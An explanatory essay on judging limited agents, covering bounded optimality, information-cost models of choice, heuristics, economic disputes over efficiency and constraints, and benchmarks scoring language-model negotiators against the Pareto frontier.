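| Bounded optimality | The program, on a given machine | The designer has to find the program |

A calculatively rational chess program would choose the right move but lose on time in a tournament. Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

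Bounded optimality avoids this by including the machine in the problem. Let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability P(e). Let U(l, M, e) be the utility of everything that happens when program l runs on M in environment e. The value of the program is

V(l, M, E) = Σ P(e) × U(l, M, e), summing over all environments e in E,

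and a program is bounded optimal if no other program in L_M has a higher value. Perfect rationality maximises the same kind of sum, but over every possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that M could never carry out in time. The utility function belongs to whoever sets the task, so the program itself need not contain one.

For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Most of them can't play chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score under tournament conditions. That program is bounded optimal for the computer, and by definition the computer can run it.

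The agent no longer faces a regress, because it just runs its program. If some deliberation about when to stop deliberating raises utility overall, the best program includes it. The designer has to find that program and decide when to stop looking, but this effort can improve many decisions. Suppose a designer uses 1,000 units of thought, each of which lowers utility by 0.1, to find a program that gains an extra 0.02 per decision. The gains make up for the loss of 100 after 5,000 decisions.

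The designer may still be unable to find such a program. Icard mentions an argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that identifying the best strategy for a limited agent is often as hard as the task itself. Evolution would face the same obstacle. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, report that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein also considers bounded optimality difficult to achieve and finds metareasoning more promising. A program that uses metareasoning monitors its own problem solving and decides whether to continue.

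### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has several neural networks, and the more accurate ones take longer. It must deal with each letter before the next one arrives.

If the time of the next arrival is known, the best program runs the most accurate network that can finish by then. If there is no deadline but each unit of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount, the best program runs the network with the highest accuracy minus the loss from its running time, as in Good's problem. If the arrival time is uncertain, a program can do better by running several networks in turn and using the answer of the most accurate one that has finished.

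Suppose one network takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another takes 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other result is worth 0.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Slow network only | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
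| Fast network, then slow network | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69 |

In the last row, the next letter has a 0.4 probability of arriving after the fast network finishes but before the slow one does, and a 0.5 probability of arriving after both finish.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose with running time along a curve like the one in Good's problem. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

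The result is a proof of concept. The designers knew every network's accuracy and running time, and the sequence was optimal only among programs built from those networks. When the networks and their accuracies have to be learned from examples, the loss is still bounded. If every learned network is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and every accuracy estimate is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short by at most ε + 2δ. If ε is 1 percentage point and δ is half a point, the loss is at most 2 points.

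### Allowing for a faster machine

A program that is bounded optimal on one computer may not be on the next model. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

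V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is a machine k times as fast. In other words, any shortfall in difficult environments can be made up by a fixed improvement in hardware.

This allows a single program to handle deadlines of every length. Suppose the designer knows the best program for a deadline of 1 second, another for 2 seconds, another for 4, and so on. The universal program runs them one after another. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, it must finish the 8-second program, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds in total on the original machine. A machine four times as fast finishes in 3.75 seconds, with a result at least as good as any the original machine could have produced in 5. Four times the speed is always enough because the running times add up to less than twice the longest one, and the longest one needed is less than twice the deadline.

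This standard is useful for designing programs, but too lenient for judging an agent on its present hardware. It can count a program as optimal even if another program does equally well on a computer one-quarter as fast.

### Putting a price on information

To apply bounded optimality, an assessor has to know what the machine can do. A different approach summarises an agent's limits in a single number. In the version that Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, sets out, the agent has a default, which gives the probability p₀(a) that it would take each action a out of habit. It then chooses new probabilities p(a) to maximise

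Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/p₀(a)), with both sums over all actions a.

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the relative entropy, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the default and is zero if they are the same. The number β represents the agent's resources, and the higher it is, the smaller the penalty for departing from the default.

At the best choice of probabilities, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that U(a) − (1/β) × ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for p(a) gives

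p(a) = p₀(a) × e^(βU(a))/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that two actions are worth 1 and 0, and that the default is to choose each half the time.

| Resource level β | Probability of the better action | Cost of information | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

If an agent always chose the better action at β = 1, the deduction for information would be about 0.69. That would leave 0.31, which is less than the agent would get by following its default. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser.

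The default matters a great deal when resources are scarce. If the agent's default is to take the better action only one time in ten, it ends up taking that action with probability 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 5. The difference in value between the actions also matters. With an even default, two actions worth 1 and 0.9, and β = 5, the agent chooses the worse action 38 per cent of the time but loses less than 0.04 in value on average.

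By this standard, even an optimal agent sometimes takes a dominated action. If one action is worth 1 in every state and another is always worth 0, an agent with β = 1 and an even default should still choose the dominated one 27 per cent of the time. A single dominated choice therefore does not show that the agent used its resources badly. An assessor would need to estimate the agent's choice probabilities from many choices.

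Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect the formula to a simple search that resembles Simon's satisficing. The agent draws options at random from its default until it accepts one, and the probability of accepting an option rises with its utility. Their simulation had a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent accepts an option of utility U with probability e^(β(U − 1)). At β = 10, it inspects about 19 options on average and gets an average utility of 0.89. At β = 100, it inspects about 200 and gets 0.99. The search would take no longer with a billion options if their utilities had the same spread.

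The weakness of this approach is that two tasks can require the same amount of information but very different amounts of computation. Suppose an agent's default is to guess each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. The formula only compares the agent's final probabilities with this default, so it gives the same penalty for always naming the third digit of π correctly as for always naming the trillionth. But the trillionth digit takes far longer to compute.

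Bhandari argues that the same model covers people and machines, since it does not depend on what an agent is made of. He also finds that the model reproduces a pattern economists associate with perfect maximisers. If consumers are compensated for their loss of purchasing power, a rise in the price of tea affects their purchases of coffee as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects their purchases of tea. In his model, this holds for average purchases at any resource level, so an assessor cannot use the pattern to judge how close an agent is to perfect rationality.

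### Explaining human errors

Psychologists use similar ideas to explain how people think. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their method resource-rational analysis. The analyst describes the problem a person has to solve, makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort they take, and works out the best way to use them. The analyst then compares the result with people's behaviour and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

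One application is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from. Suppose someone starts 100 units away from the right answer, and t units of thought reduce the error to 100 × e^(−t). They lose 1 point for each unit of error and 10 points for each unit of thought. They should stop when a little more thought would lose them as many points as it saves, which happens when the error is down to 10. A person who started too high should therefore end up 10 too high, and one who started too low, 10 too low. Their answers differ by 20 because of an irrelevant starting point, yet both have made the best use of their time. If the penalty for thinking doubled, each would stop 20 units away.

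This kind of explanation makes testable predictions, such as that people will adjust further from the anchor when accuracy matters more. But the predictions depend on how much weight the analyst gives to time and effort, and an analyst who can choose that weight freely could justify almost any habit. Simon himself doubted the approach. According to Icard, he thought people handle hard problems in fairly arbitrary ways that are unlikely to be optimal under any constraints worth studying. Icard answers that an analyst can measure how good a solution is without assuming that the mind has found the best one.

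### Games in which thinking costs something

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extended the idea to several agents. In their games, each player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on both the outcome and the computing resources the program uses.

Even a small penalty for randomising can leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose that winning at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a tie is worth 0, and that choosing at random carries a penalty of 0.1 while playing a fixed move carries none. Neither player can randomise in an equilibrium, because some fixed move would do at least as well against the other player's strategy and avoid the penalty. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could win by switching. So the game has no equilibrium, whereas without the penalty it has one in which both players pick each move a third of the time. An assessor therefore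 couldn't grade agents in this game by their distance from equilibrium.

In other games, a charge for computation helps the players. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, a charge for memory can sustain cooperation between automata, just as Neyman's limit on memory did. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, a strategy that takes two states. Those two states are free, but each additional state reduces a player's score by 0.03 points. A player who defected only in the last round would gain 2 points but lose 2.94 for the 98 additional states needed to count the rounds. Neither player therefore has a reason to change strategy, and the outcome is Pareto-optimal.

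The result depends on which computations reduce a player's payoff. If having the second state reduced it too, each player would do better by dropping the state it uses to punish defection, since it never has to punish anyone. The other player could then defect without being punished.

### Budgets for AI agents

Developers of AI agents now face Good's problem in practice. An agent based on a language model can run more searches, call paid services or ask a person for help before it acts. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that such an agent constantly has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on its decisions, and how much risk to take.

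Operating systems usually set fixed limits on programs and stop any that exceed them. Foster considers this inadequate for agents, because a fixed limit doesn't account for what the goal is worth and may take effect only after the agent has spent a lot of money or done something irreversible. He proposes budgets that the agent can reason about, with controls that predict spending before it happens. An agent running out of money could then simplify its plan or ask for more instead of failing abruptly. The paper is an argument for a research programme and does not test such budgets.

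A small calculation shows why the value of the goal matters. Suppose that a coding agent has a task that is either impossible or solvable, with equal probability. If the task is solvable, each attempt succeeds with probability one half. An attempt costs $1 and a solution is worth $12. After n failures, the probability that the task is solvable is

0.5ⁿ/(0.5ⁿ + 1).

After two failures it is 0.2, so another attempt has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.5 × $12 = $1.20 and is worth making. After three failures, the expected benefit is only $0.67, so the agent should give up. With this rule, the agent gains about $2.88 per task on average. With a fixed limit of ten attempts, it would solve more tasks but lose about half a cent per task on average. If a solution were worth $60, the agent should give up after five failures, so making the solution worth five times as much justifies only two more attempts.

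An evaluator who counted only solved tasks would rank the agent with ten attempts first, but one who subtracted costs would rank it last. An agent doesn't have to work out the stopping rule each time, because its designer can do so once and write it into the program, given good estimates of how often tasks are impossible and how often attempts succeed.

### The case for simple heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues reject the assumption behind all of these standards, that the best way to judge a limited agent is to compare it with an optimum. They study heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. Heuristics save effort, and an agent that can't carry out a complex calculation has to use them. Gigerenzer claims that they can also be more accurate than complex methods.

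The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the psychologist Robin Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Dawes weighted the two frequencies equally instead of estimating the best weights from data. Later comparisons found that equal weighting, or tallying, often predicts better than linear regression when there is little data.

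The reason is that estimated weights contain errors of their own. Suppose an outcome depends on five independent cues, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The true weights are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and the outcome includes random noise with a variance of 4. Giving every cue a weight of 1 adds 0.4 to the average squared prediction error, because the weights are slightly wrong. Estimating the weights by regression from n cases adds 20/(n − 6) on average, if the cues are normally distributed.

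| Number of cases | Error added by tallying | Error added by regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| 56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Tallying is better than regression with fewer than 56 cases and worse with more. This supports Gigerenzer's view that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to an environment. It does not refute expected utility maximisation, because regression is not the best possible use of 20 cases. A statistician who expected the weights to be close to 1 could combine the advantages of both methods by shrinking the estimates towards 1. The James–Stein estimator shrinks measurements towards zero in much the same way. Defenders of heuristics can answer that people often have no reliable basis for such expectations. Icard also notes these defenders' finding that people do worse when they attempt a supposedly optimal method.

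Bounded optimality is compatible with all of this, since the best program for a machine may be a simple heuristic. The disagreement is about whether the optimum is worth discussing if nobody can find it. For grading agents, it is often enough to show that one available program does better than another on the same hardware, which does not require knowing the best one.

A good heuristic can still lead to a bad choice. In one of Thorstad's examples, a traveller books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, has at least three stars, includes breakfast and is within five miles of a conference. She rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, then books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Simon would have called her choice procedurally rational because it resulted from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad thinks her method was rational but her choice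 was not, and he points out that she would probably change the booking if someone showed her the two rooms side by side.

His distinction also limits when satisficing is justified. He discusses the philosopher Michael Slote's example of a home-seller who could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk but declines because the lower price is good enough. Unlike the traveller, who avoided comparing every hotel, the home-seller saves nothing by settling for less.

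## If every limit counts as a constraint, is every outcome optimal?

The house seller, the bargainers with private values and the mail sorter all fall short of what an agent without limits could achieve, as does every other real agent, so all of them fail by that standard. They would all pass if an assessor counted every limit as a constraint, including an agent's habits and the flaws in its program, because whatever stopped an agent from doing better must have been a limit of some kind. Neither standard can be used to tell which agents acted well. Economists and legal scholars have argued over both parts of this dilemma, mostly in disputes about markets.

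### Demsetz's charge against Arrow

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow expected competitive markets to devote too few resources to research. Research is risky, and inventors can't pass on much of the risk, because insurance against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. They also find it hard to charge for a discovery, since using it tends to reveal it. Once a discovery exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so any substantial price keeps away people who could have used it.

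Suppose a discovery costs $100 to make and nothing to share. Five firms would each save $30 by using it, and five others would each save $10. The total saving is $200, so the discovery is worth making. If anyone can copy it, the inventor can't recover the $100 and won't begin. With a patent and a single price, the inventor earns the most by charging $30, which brings in $150, but the five firms that would save $10 go without. The net gain is then $50. It would be $100 if someone paid for the research and gave the result away.

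Arrow concluded that an optimal allocation would require the government, or some other agency not run for profit, to finance research. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz replied that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal one. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other instead.

The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a sympathetic account, describes three fallacies that Demsetz found in Arrow's paper. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to infer from the market's faults alone that the government would do better. In the example, a public agency achieves the full $100 only if it picks the right project and wastes nothing. If it wastes more than $50, the patent is better. The "free lunch" fallacy is to call an arrangement inefficient because it lacks something that would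 be costly to provide. The "people could be different" fallacy is to blame an arrangement for human traits such as dislike of risk, or carelessness once insured. Demsetz pointed out that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. He thought that insurance, likewise, was not inefficient just because insurers refuse to cover some risks.

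Demsetz still allowed an assessor to measure every practical alternative against an ideal and choose the one likely to come closest (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021).

His charge was partly fair. Arrow had written that free enterprise underinvests "as compared with an ideal", and his last pages discuss how hard it would be for a government to decide how much to spend and to make its contractors efficient. But he reached his conclusion before making that comparison. C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation made some of the comparison in a comment printed with the paper. He recalled that before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense to compete for a production contract from the US Army Air Corps. By the time he wrote, they usually competed with drawings and optimistic estimates, and the Air Force then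 paid the winner's costs when it no longer had a competing company to use instead.

Demsetz's own argument has a gap, however, because something can be missing from the market without being too expensive. Arrow's ideal economy, like the first welfare theorem, requires a market for every contingency. Demsetz asked readers to suppose that such markets would cost more to run than they are worth, and said that this would explain their absence. The Fraser Institute chapter goes further, treating their absence as a success on the grounds that markets weed out whatever costs more than its value. But the unpatented discovery is also missing from the market, even though it would save $200 at a cost of $100.

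### Second best

An ideal can also mislead an assessor about how to improve things. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when at least one condition of the ideal can't be met, meeting more of the others may make matters worse.

Suppose one factory is the only seller of a product. Buyers will pay 10 − q per unit for q units. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the pollution from making it does 4 worth of harm to the neighbours. The ideal requires both competition and a pollution charge of 4 per unit.

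| Arrangement | Units sold | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution charge | 4 | 8 |
| Competition, no pollution charge | 8 | 0 |
| Monopoly, pollution charge of 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Competition, pollution charge of 4 | 4 | 8 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, which happens to limit pollution by exactly the right amount. Correcting only the monopoly or only the pollution problem therefore lowers total welfare.

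The idea is older than the 1956 article, and the encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* finds it in Pareto's own writing on free trade and protection. Economists still dispute its practical implications. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that if even the second-best outcome is out of reach, the best policy in quite general circumstances is to meet the conditions for the ideal outcome one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected this and held to the original finding that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

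*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem's mathematics applies far beyond economics, and cases are easy to find among limited agents. In Hirshleifer's example, a weather forecast gave A and B better information but left both worse off, because they could no longer insure each other. In Neyman's repeated prisoner's dilemma, players with unlimited memory score less than players with limited memory. An assessor therefore can't rank agents by how many conditions of perfect rationality they meet, and has to compare their results directly.

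### Calabresi's argument

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took the opposite approach in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991). He started from transaction costs, which the economist Ronald Coase had made central to the study of markets and firms. Besides the obvious costs of finding partners and negotiating and enforcing agreements, Calabresi included problems of knowledge and rationality, and failures to agree on how to divide a gain.

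Suppose a change would benefit some people by 10 and harm others by 6. The winners could compensate the losers and still be 4 better off, but if arranging the payments costs 5, they won't make the deal. Without compensation, the change isn't a Pareto improvement. If someone invents a way to arrange the payments for 3, everyone can gain. Most economists would say that society has then removed an inefficiency and moved to the Pareto frontier. Calabresi objected that a cheaper way to arrange payments is an innovation, just like an engine with less friction, and nobody calls today's engines inefficient because a better one may exist tomorrow. In his view, society was already on the frontier, and the invention moved the frontier outward.

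He argues that a Pareto improvement harms nobody, so nobody who understood it would object. If everyone knew of such a change and could bring it about, they would already have done so. If they haven't, either someone expects to lose or the people concerned lack the knowledge or organisation to make the change. These obstacles are real limits on what is feasible. He concludes that no feasible Pareto improvement ever remains, so the status quo is always Pareto optimal.

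Even mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test. Calabresi notes that the prisoners lack an organisation to enforce their silence, and that creating one might be too expensive or might harm the jailer. He also counts people as worse off if they disapprove of a change or envy those who gain from it, so a single objector is enough to rule a change out.

Calabresi thought the status quo might be far from the best that people could achieve, and he wanted economists to stop hiding judgements about winners and losers behind a criterion that appears neutral.

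The weakest premise is that people make known improvements at once. Suppose A and B both know that swapping X and Y would take them from (4,3) to (8,9), but after a week they still haven't swapped. In a footnote, Calabresi counts such delay as another transaction cost. This rules out any counterexample to the premise, but it also makes the premise empty. Saying that A and B were at an optimum all week then means only that something kept them from swapping, whether it was a locked door or laziness.

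A change may also fail to happen even though nobody objects to it. Suppose a change would benefit each of 1,000 people by $1, and organising it would cost $50. Nobody will pay $50 to gain $1, so nothing happens unless someone can collect contributions. A body with the power to collect 5 cents from each person could organise the change and leave everyone a net 95 cents better off. Calabresi would answer that people would already be using such a body if it were available and nobody expected to lose from it, but that answer assumes the premise in question.

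### Greenwald and Stiglitz's reply

A much stronger reply accepts that the costs of information are real. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, show that markets are generally inefficient even when these costs are taken into account. Taxes and subsidies can usually make someone better off and nobody worse off, even if the government has no more information than market participants do. They remark that supporters of the common view that markets would be efficient in this sense had suggested it but never proved it.

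Their proof depends on what a small tax does to prices. In the textbook model, a price change helps sellers exactly as much as it hurts buyers, so these effects cancel. People also buy slightly different amounts, but this hardly matters to them because the last unit they bought was worth just what they paid for it. With imperfect information, the tax can also have an effect that doesn't cancel, by changing something that affects people's welfare but that nobody takes into account, such as how careful insured people are on average.

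Greenwald and Stiglitz use alcohol and accidents as an example. Suppose identical households each get a benefit of 10x − x²/2 from drinking x units, which cost 4 each to produce. Every unit adds 1 to insurers' expected accident claims, which they pass on in premiums. But the premium depends on average drinking, so one household can't noticeably lower it by drinking less. Each household therefore ignores the claims and drinks 6 units. Now suppose the government taxes alcohol and shares the revenue equally among households.

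| Tax per unit | Units drunk | Benefit minus production cost | Claims due to drinking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 17.995 | 5.9 | 12.095 |
| 1 | 5 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

A tax of t reduces claims by t and reduces the enjoyment of drinking, net of production cost, by t²/2. A tax of 0.1, for example, reduces claims by 0.1 and net enjoyment by only 0.005. A small tax therefore always helps, but a large one can do harm. A tax of 1 is a Pareto improvement because every household gains from it.

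Greenwald and Stiglitz's general formula for the net gain per unit of a small tax is

Π − B,

where Π is the rise in profits, and B the rise in the spending that households need to stay equally well off, caused by changes in quantities such as average care. In the example, Π is 0 and B is −1, so the gain is 1 per unit of tax. If a market is efficient, the difference must be zero for every possible tax. That happens if no tax affects these quantities, or if Π and B happen to be equal.

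In this example, neither the government nor the insurers know how much any household drinks. But the government can tax every sale, while an insurer can charge only for drinking it can observe. The government's advantage is therefore its power to tax, not extra information. If insurers could observe every purchase that affects accidents, the tax could not improve the outcome.

The result also undermines Demsetz's comparison with iron ore. A mining company pays for its own digging, so it has reason to compare the cost with the value of the ore. But a careless policyholder's claims raise everyone's premiums, so nobody compares the cost of carelessness with its benefits. Even if insurers offer the best contracts they can, a tax could still improve the outcome.

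The proof assumes that firms and households take prices as given and that supply equals demand. If people differ, the government must also compensate those who lose from the tax. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that it can generally do this without knowing which type of consumer each person is, if it knows what each type is like and can tax more kinds of goods than there are types. They admit that they can no longer give simple policy advice when an economy has several distortions at once. In a footnote they add that they ignore the politics of passing such taxes, so critics may deny that they have shown the improvement is possible.

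Demsetz could fairly press that last point, since a real government might set the tax at 3, which would leave each household worse off than with no tax. Calabresi could go further and count the political obstacles as another transaction cost, which would make the untaxed market optimal again. But the theorem shows that the market is not optimal given its information alone, so anyone who calls it optimal has to state and defend an added constraint on what governments can do.

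Greenwald and Stiglitz discuss a definition of optimality that Sanford Grossman proposed in 1977, under which markets with limited opportunities to share risk are efficient. His definition treats the transfers between people in each future state as fixed. Greenwald and Stiglitz object that this constraint has no natural interpretation in a market, because taxes change prices and therefore the size of those transfers.

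### Excuses for a program

Bounded optimality, the standard of running the best program that a given machine can run, faces the same dilemma. It treats the machine as the constraint, so the assessor has to say where the machine ends and the program begins. If the description of the machine includes everything that determines its behaviour, the machine can run only one program, which is therefore the best. A poor chess program would then be bounded optimal on a machine defined so that it could play no other way.

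The models that put a price on information offer even more freedom. They predict an agent's choices from its default habits and a number β that represents its resources. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and an agent takes the better action only 10 per cent of the time. If we set β at 1, that behaviour is optimal for an agent whose default is to take the better action about 4 per cent of the time. If we set β at 5, it is optimal for one whose default is about 0.07 per cent. In fact, for any value of β and any choice probabilities above zero, some default makes the behaviour optimal. Rearranging the earlier formula for the agent's choices gives that default:

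p₀(a) = p(a) × e^(−βU(a))/Z,

where p(a) is now the observed probability of action a, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A model that fits every possible pattern of choices is no evidence that an agent uses its resources well.

The excuses make different predictions once the assessor stops adjusting them. Suppose the stakes double, so that the better action is worth 2. If β is 1 and the default stays the same, the agent should now take the better action 23 per cent of the time. If β is 5, it should do so 94 per cent of the time. An agent that still takes it 10 per cent of the time fits neither account. An assessor could then set β to zero, meaning that the agent devotes no resources to the choice, but this excuse would be hard to maintain if the computer had recorded the agent using a minute of processing time on it.

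### Fixing the constraints first

Assessors can avoid this problem by deciding which limits count, and measuring them, before they judge the behaviour. The evidence for a limit must come from something other than the failure that the limit is supposed to excuse. An assessor can use a clock to measure how much time a program had and a log to check what information it received. An assessor can also estimate an agent's default behaviour by observing what it chooses when it has no time to think, then use that estimate to predict what it will choose when it has more time.

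The assessor must also exclude from the constraints whatever they want to grade. The two programs that held 50 items each, for example, missed a one-for-one swap that would have benefited both.

| What the assessor holds fixed | Could the programs have done better? |
|---|---|
| The items and their values | Yes, and an unlimited search would find the best exchange |
| Also the computer and a limit of one minute | Yes, since they had time to check every one-for-one swap |
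| Also the programs' code | No, since the same code would miss the swap again |

The second row is the right one for grading the programs, because the third would leave nothing to grade. Which row is right depends on whose work is being graded. For a company that builds an agent on another firm's language model, the model is a constraint, while the instructions and tools the company gives it are choices. For the firm that trained the model, the model itself is a choice.

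Once an assessor has fixed the constraints, agents can fall short of the optimum. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's bargaining example, traders who gain less than 9/64 on average could do better, at least under different rules. The chosen constraints can also turn out to be wrong. A pair that gains 0.13 on average over many trades has achieved 104 per cent of 1/8, the most that a fixed price allows. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the pair can't have been confined to a fixed price, and the assessor has used the wrong benchmark.

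Measurement doesn't settle which limits ought to count. The two programs' one-minute time limit is a fact, but somebody chose it. If an extra minute would cost $1 and bring in $5, the fault lies with the person who set the limit, not with the programs. Calabresi suggests sorting obstacles into failures of technology, organisation, knowledge and persuasion, then asking which would be cheapest to remove and who would gain or lose. The answers depend on how far ahead the evaluator looks, because an obstacle that nobody can remove today may be easy to remove within a year.

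Evaluators also have to decide which alternatives are realistic, and they may disagree, as Demsetz and Arrow did about public research. An evaluator can make these choices visible by publishing the constraints in advance and reporting scores under more than one set. Someone who thinks the programs should have requested more time can then look up their scores with two minutes.

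## How do AI agents score on Pareto optimality, and what do the scores show?

Researchers who test AI agents as negotiators decide in advance what each agent wants, what it knows and how many rounds it has. They can therefore work out the best possible deal and compare it with the one the agents reached. In tests published in 2026, language models nearly always reached a deal, but ratings of those deals ranged from near-perfect to poor, in large part because the tests used different measures.

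### From a conversation to a score

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu et al., 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which agents buy and sell shop goods, restaurant meals, taxi rides and apartment rentals. All the agents in a task see the same pictures and product description, but each agent's prompt also has a private section. This section gives the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept, and what other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease, are worth to that agent. The agents are instructed to keep these figures secret. Each message must include a complete contract in a machine-readable format, and the agents have a deal when both submit the same contract within 20 rounds.

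Let V be the most the buyer would pay before counting the other terms, C the least the seller would accept, and p the price. The two utilities, in dollars, are

U_b = V − p + value of the other terms to the buyer,

U_s = p − C + value of the other terms to the seller.

The price cancels out when we add them, so it only divides the gain, while the other terms can make the gain larger or smaller. Let Z be the largest total that any contract could produce. A deal in round t that leaves neither side with a loss scores

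0.99^(t−1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × (U_b/Z) × (U_s/Z)),

and a failed negotiation scores about −2.6. Only an immediate deal that produces the largest total and splits it equally scores 100.

Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a phone and the seller would accept $70. Express delivery is worth another $20 to the buyer and costs the seller $5, so Z is $30 + $15 = $45.

| Contract | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Share of largest total | Score in round 1 |
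|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80, standard delivery | 20 | 10 | 67% | 51.6 |
| $80, express delivery | 40 | 5 | 100% | 51.6 |
| $97.50, express delivery | 22.50 | 22.50 | 100% | 100 |

The first two contracts get the same score for different reasons. The first wastes a third of the possible gain, while the second wastes none but gives the buyer eight times the seller's gain. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether the agents missed the Pareto frontier. Liu and colleagues also measure how close each deal came to it.

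The frontier is much easier to reach when price is the only term. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a buyer who would pay up to b meets a seller who would accept s or more. Any price between s and b is Pareto optimal, so the agents can miss the frontier only by failing to trade when b exceeds s, or by trading when it doesn't. Bergemann and colleagues therefore use the deal rate to measure efficiency. They measure each agent's success by its share of the gain, which for the buyer at price p is (b − p)/(b − s), and they count violations, in which an agent accepts a deal that is worse for it than no deal.

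### Measured against the best possible deal

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models, and had each model play both buyers and sellers. Each model ran out of time in at most 8.2 per cent of its negotiations, but the deals captured only 57 to 67 per cent of the largest possible gain on average. Claude came within five percentage points of the frontier most often, in 21.2 per cent of its deals, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. No model made deals that were both near the frontier and reasonably even more than 8.9 per cent of the time. On the frontier itself, "reasonably even" means that each side gets at least 28 per cent of the gain. Gemini had the highest overall score, at 42.3 out of 100. Claude scored only 34.8, partly because many of its efficient deals were lopsided.

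The averages also suggest that some contracts were worse than no deal for one side. Deals made by InternVL3-38B, the lowest-scoring model, captured 57 per cent of the possible gain on average, but this falls to 29 per cent if failed negotiations and loss-making contracts count as zero. The model ran out of time in just 8.2 per cent of cases, far too few to explain the drop.

Scores averaged 30.7 in markets with several buyers or sellers, compared with 36.4 in markets with one of each. The scoring method may explain part of this difference. In a larger market, Z is the gain available to the best-matched pair, so two agents can agree on the best contract open to them and still lose points because one of them should have found a different partner.

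All of these figures compare the agents with the first-best, which agents with private values generally can't reach. The 84 per cent limit for one buyer and one seller doesn't apply here, because it depends on how the values are distributed. Liu and colleagues don't calculate an equivalent limit, so we don't know how much of the missing third of the gain the agents could have captured.

Researchers can measure the effect of secrecy by giving agents more information. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that fuller disclosure can lead language models to agree more often but divide the gains less evenly. When the agents could exchange only a few messages, full information increased the share that went to the agent that moved first. Every completed trade in the study's markets produced the same total gain, so disclosure could improve efficiency only by producing more deals.

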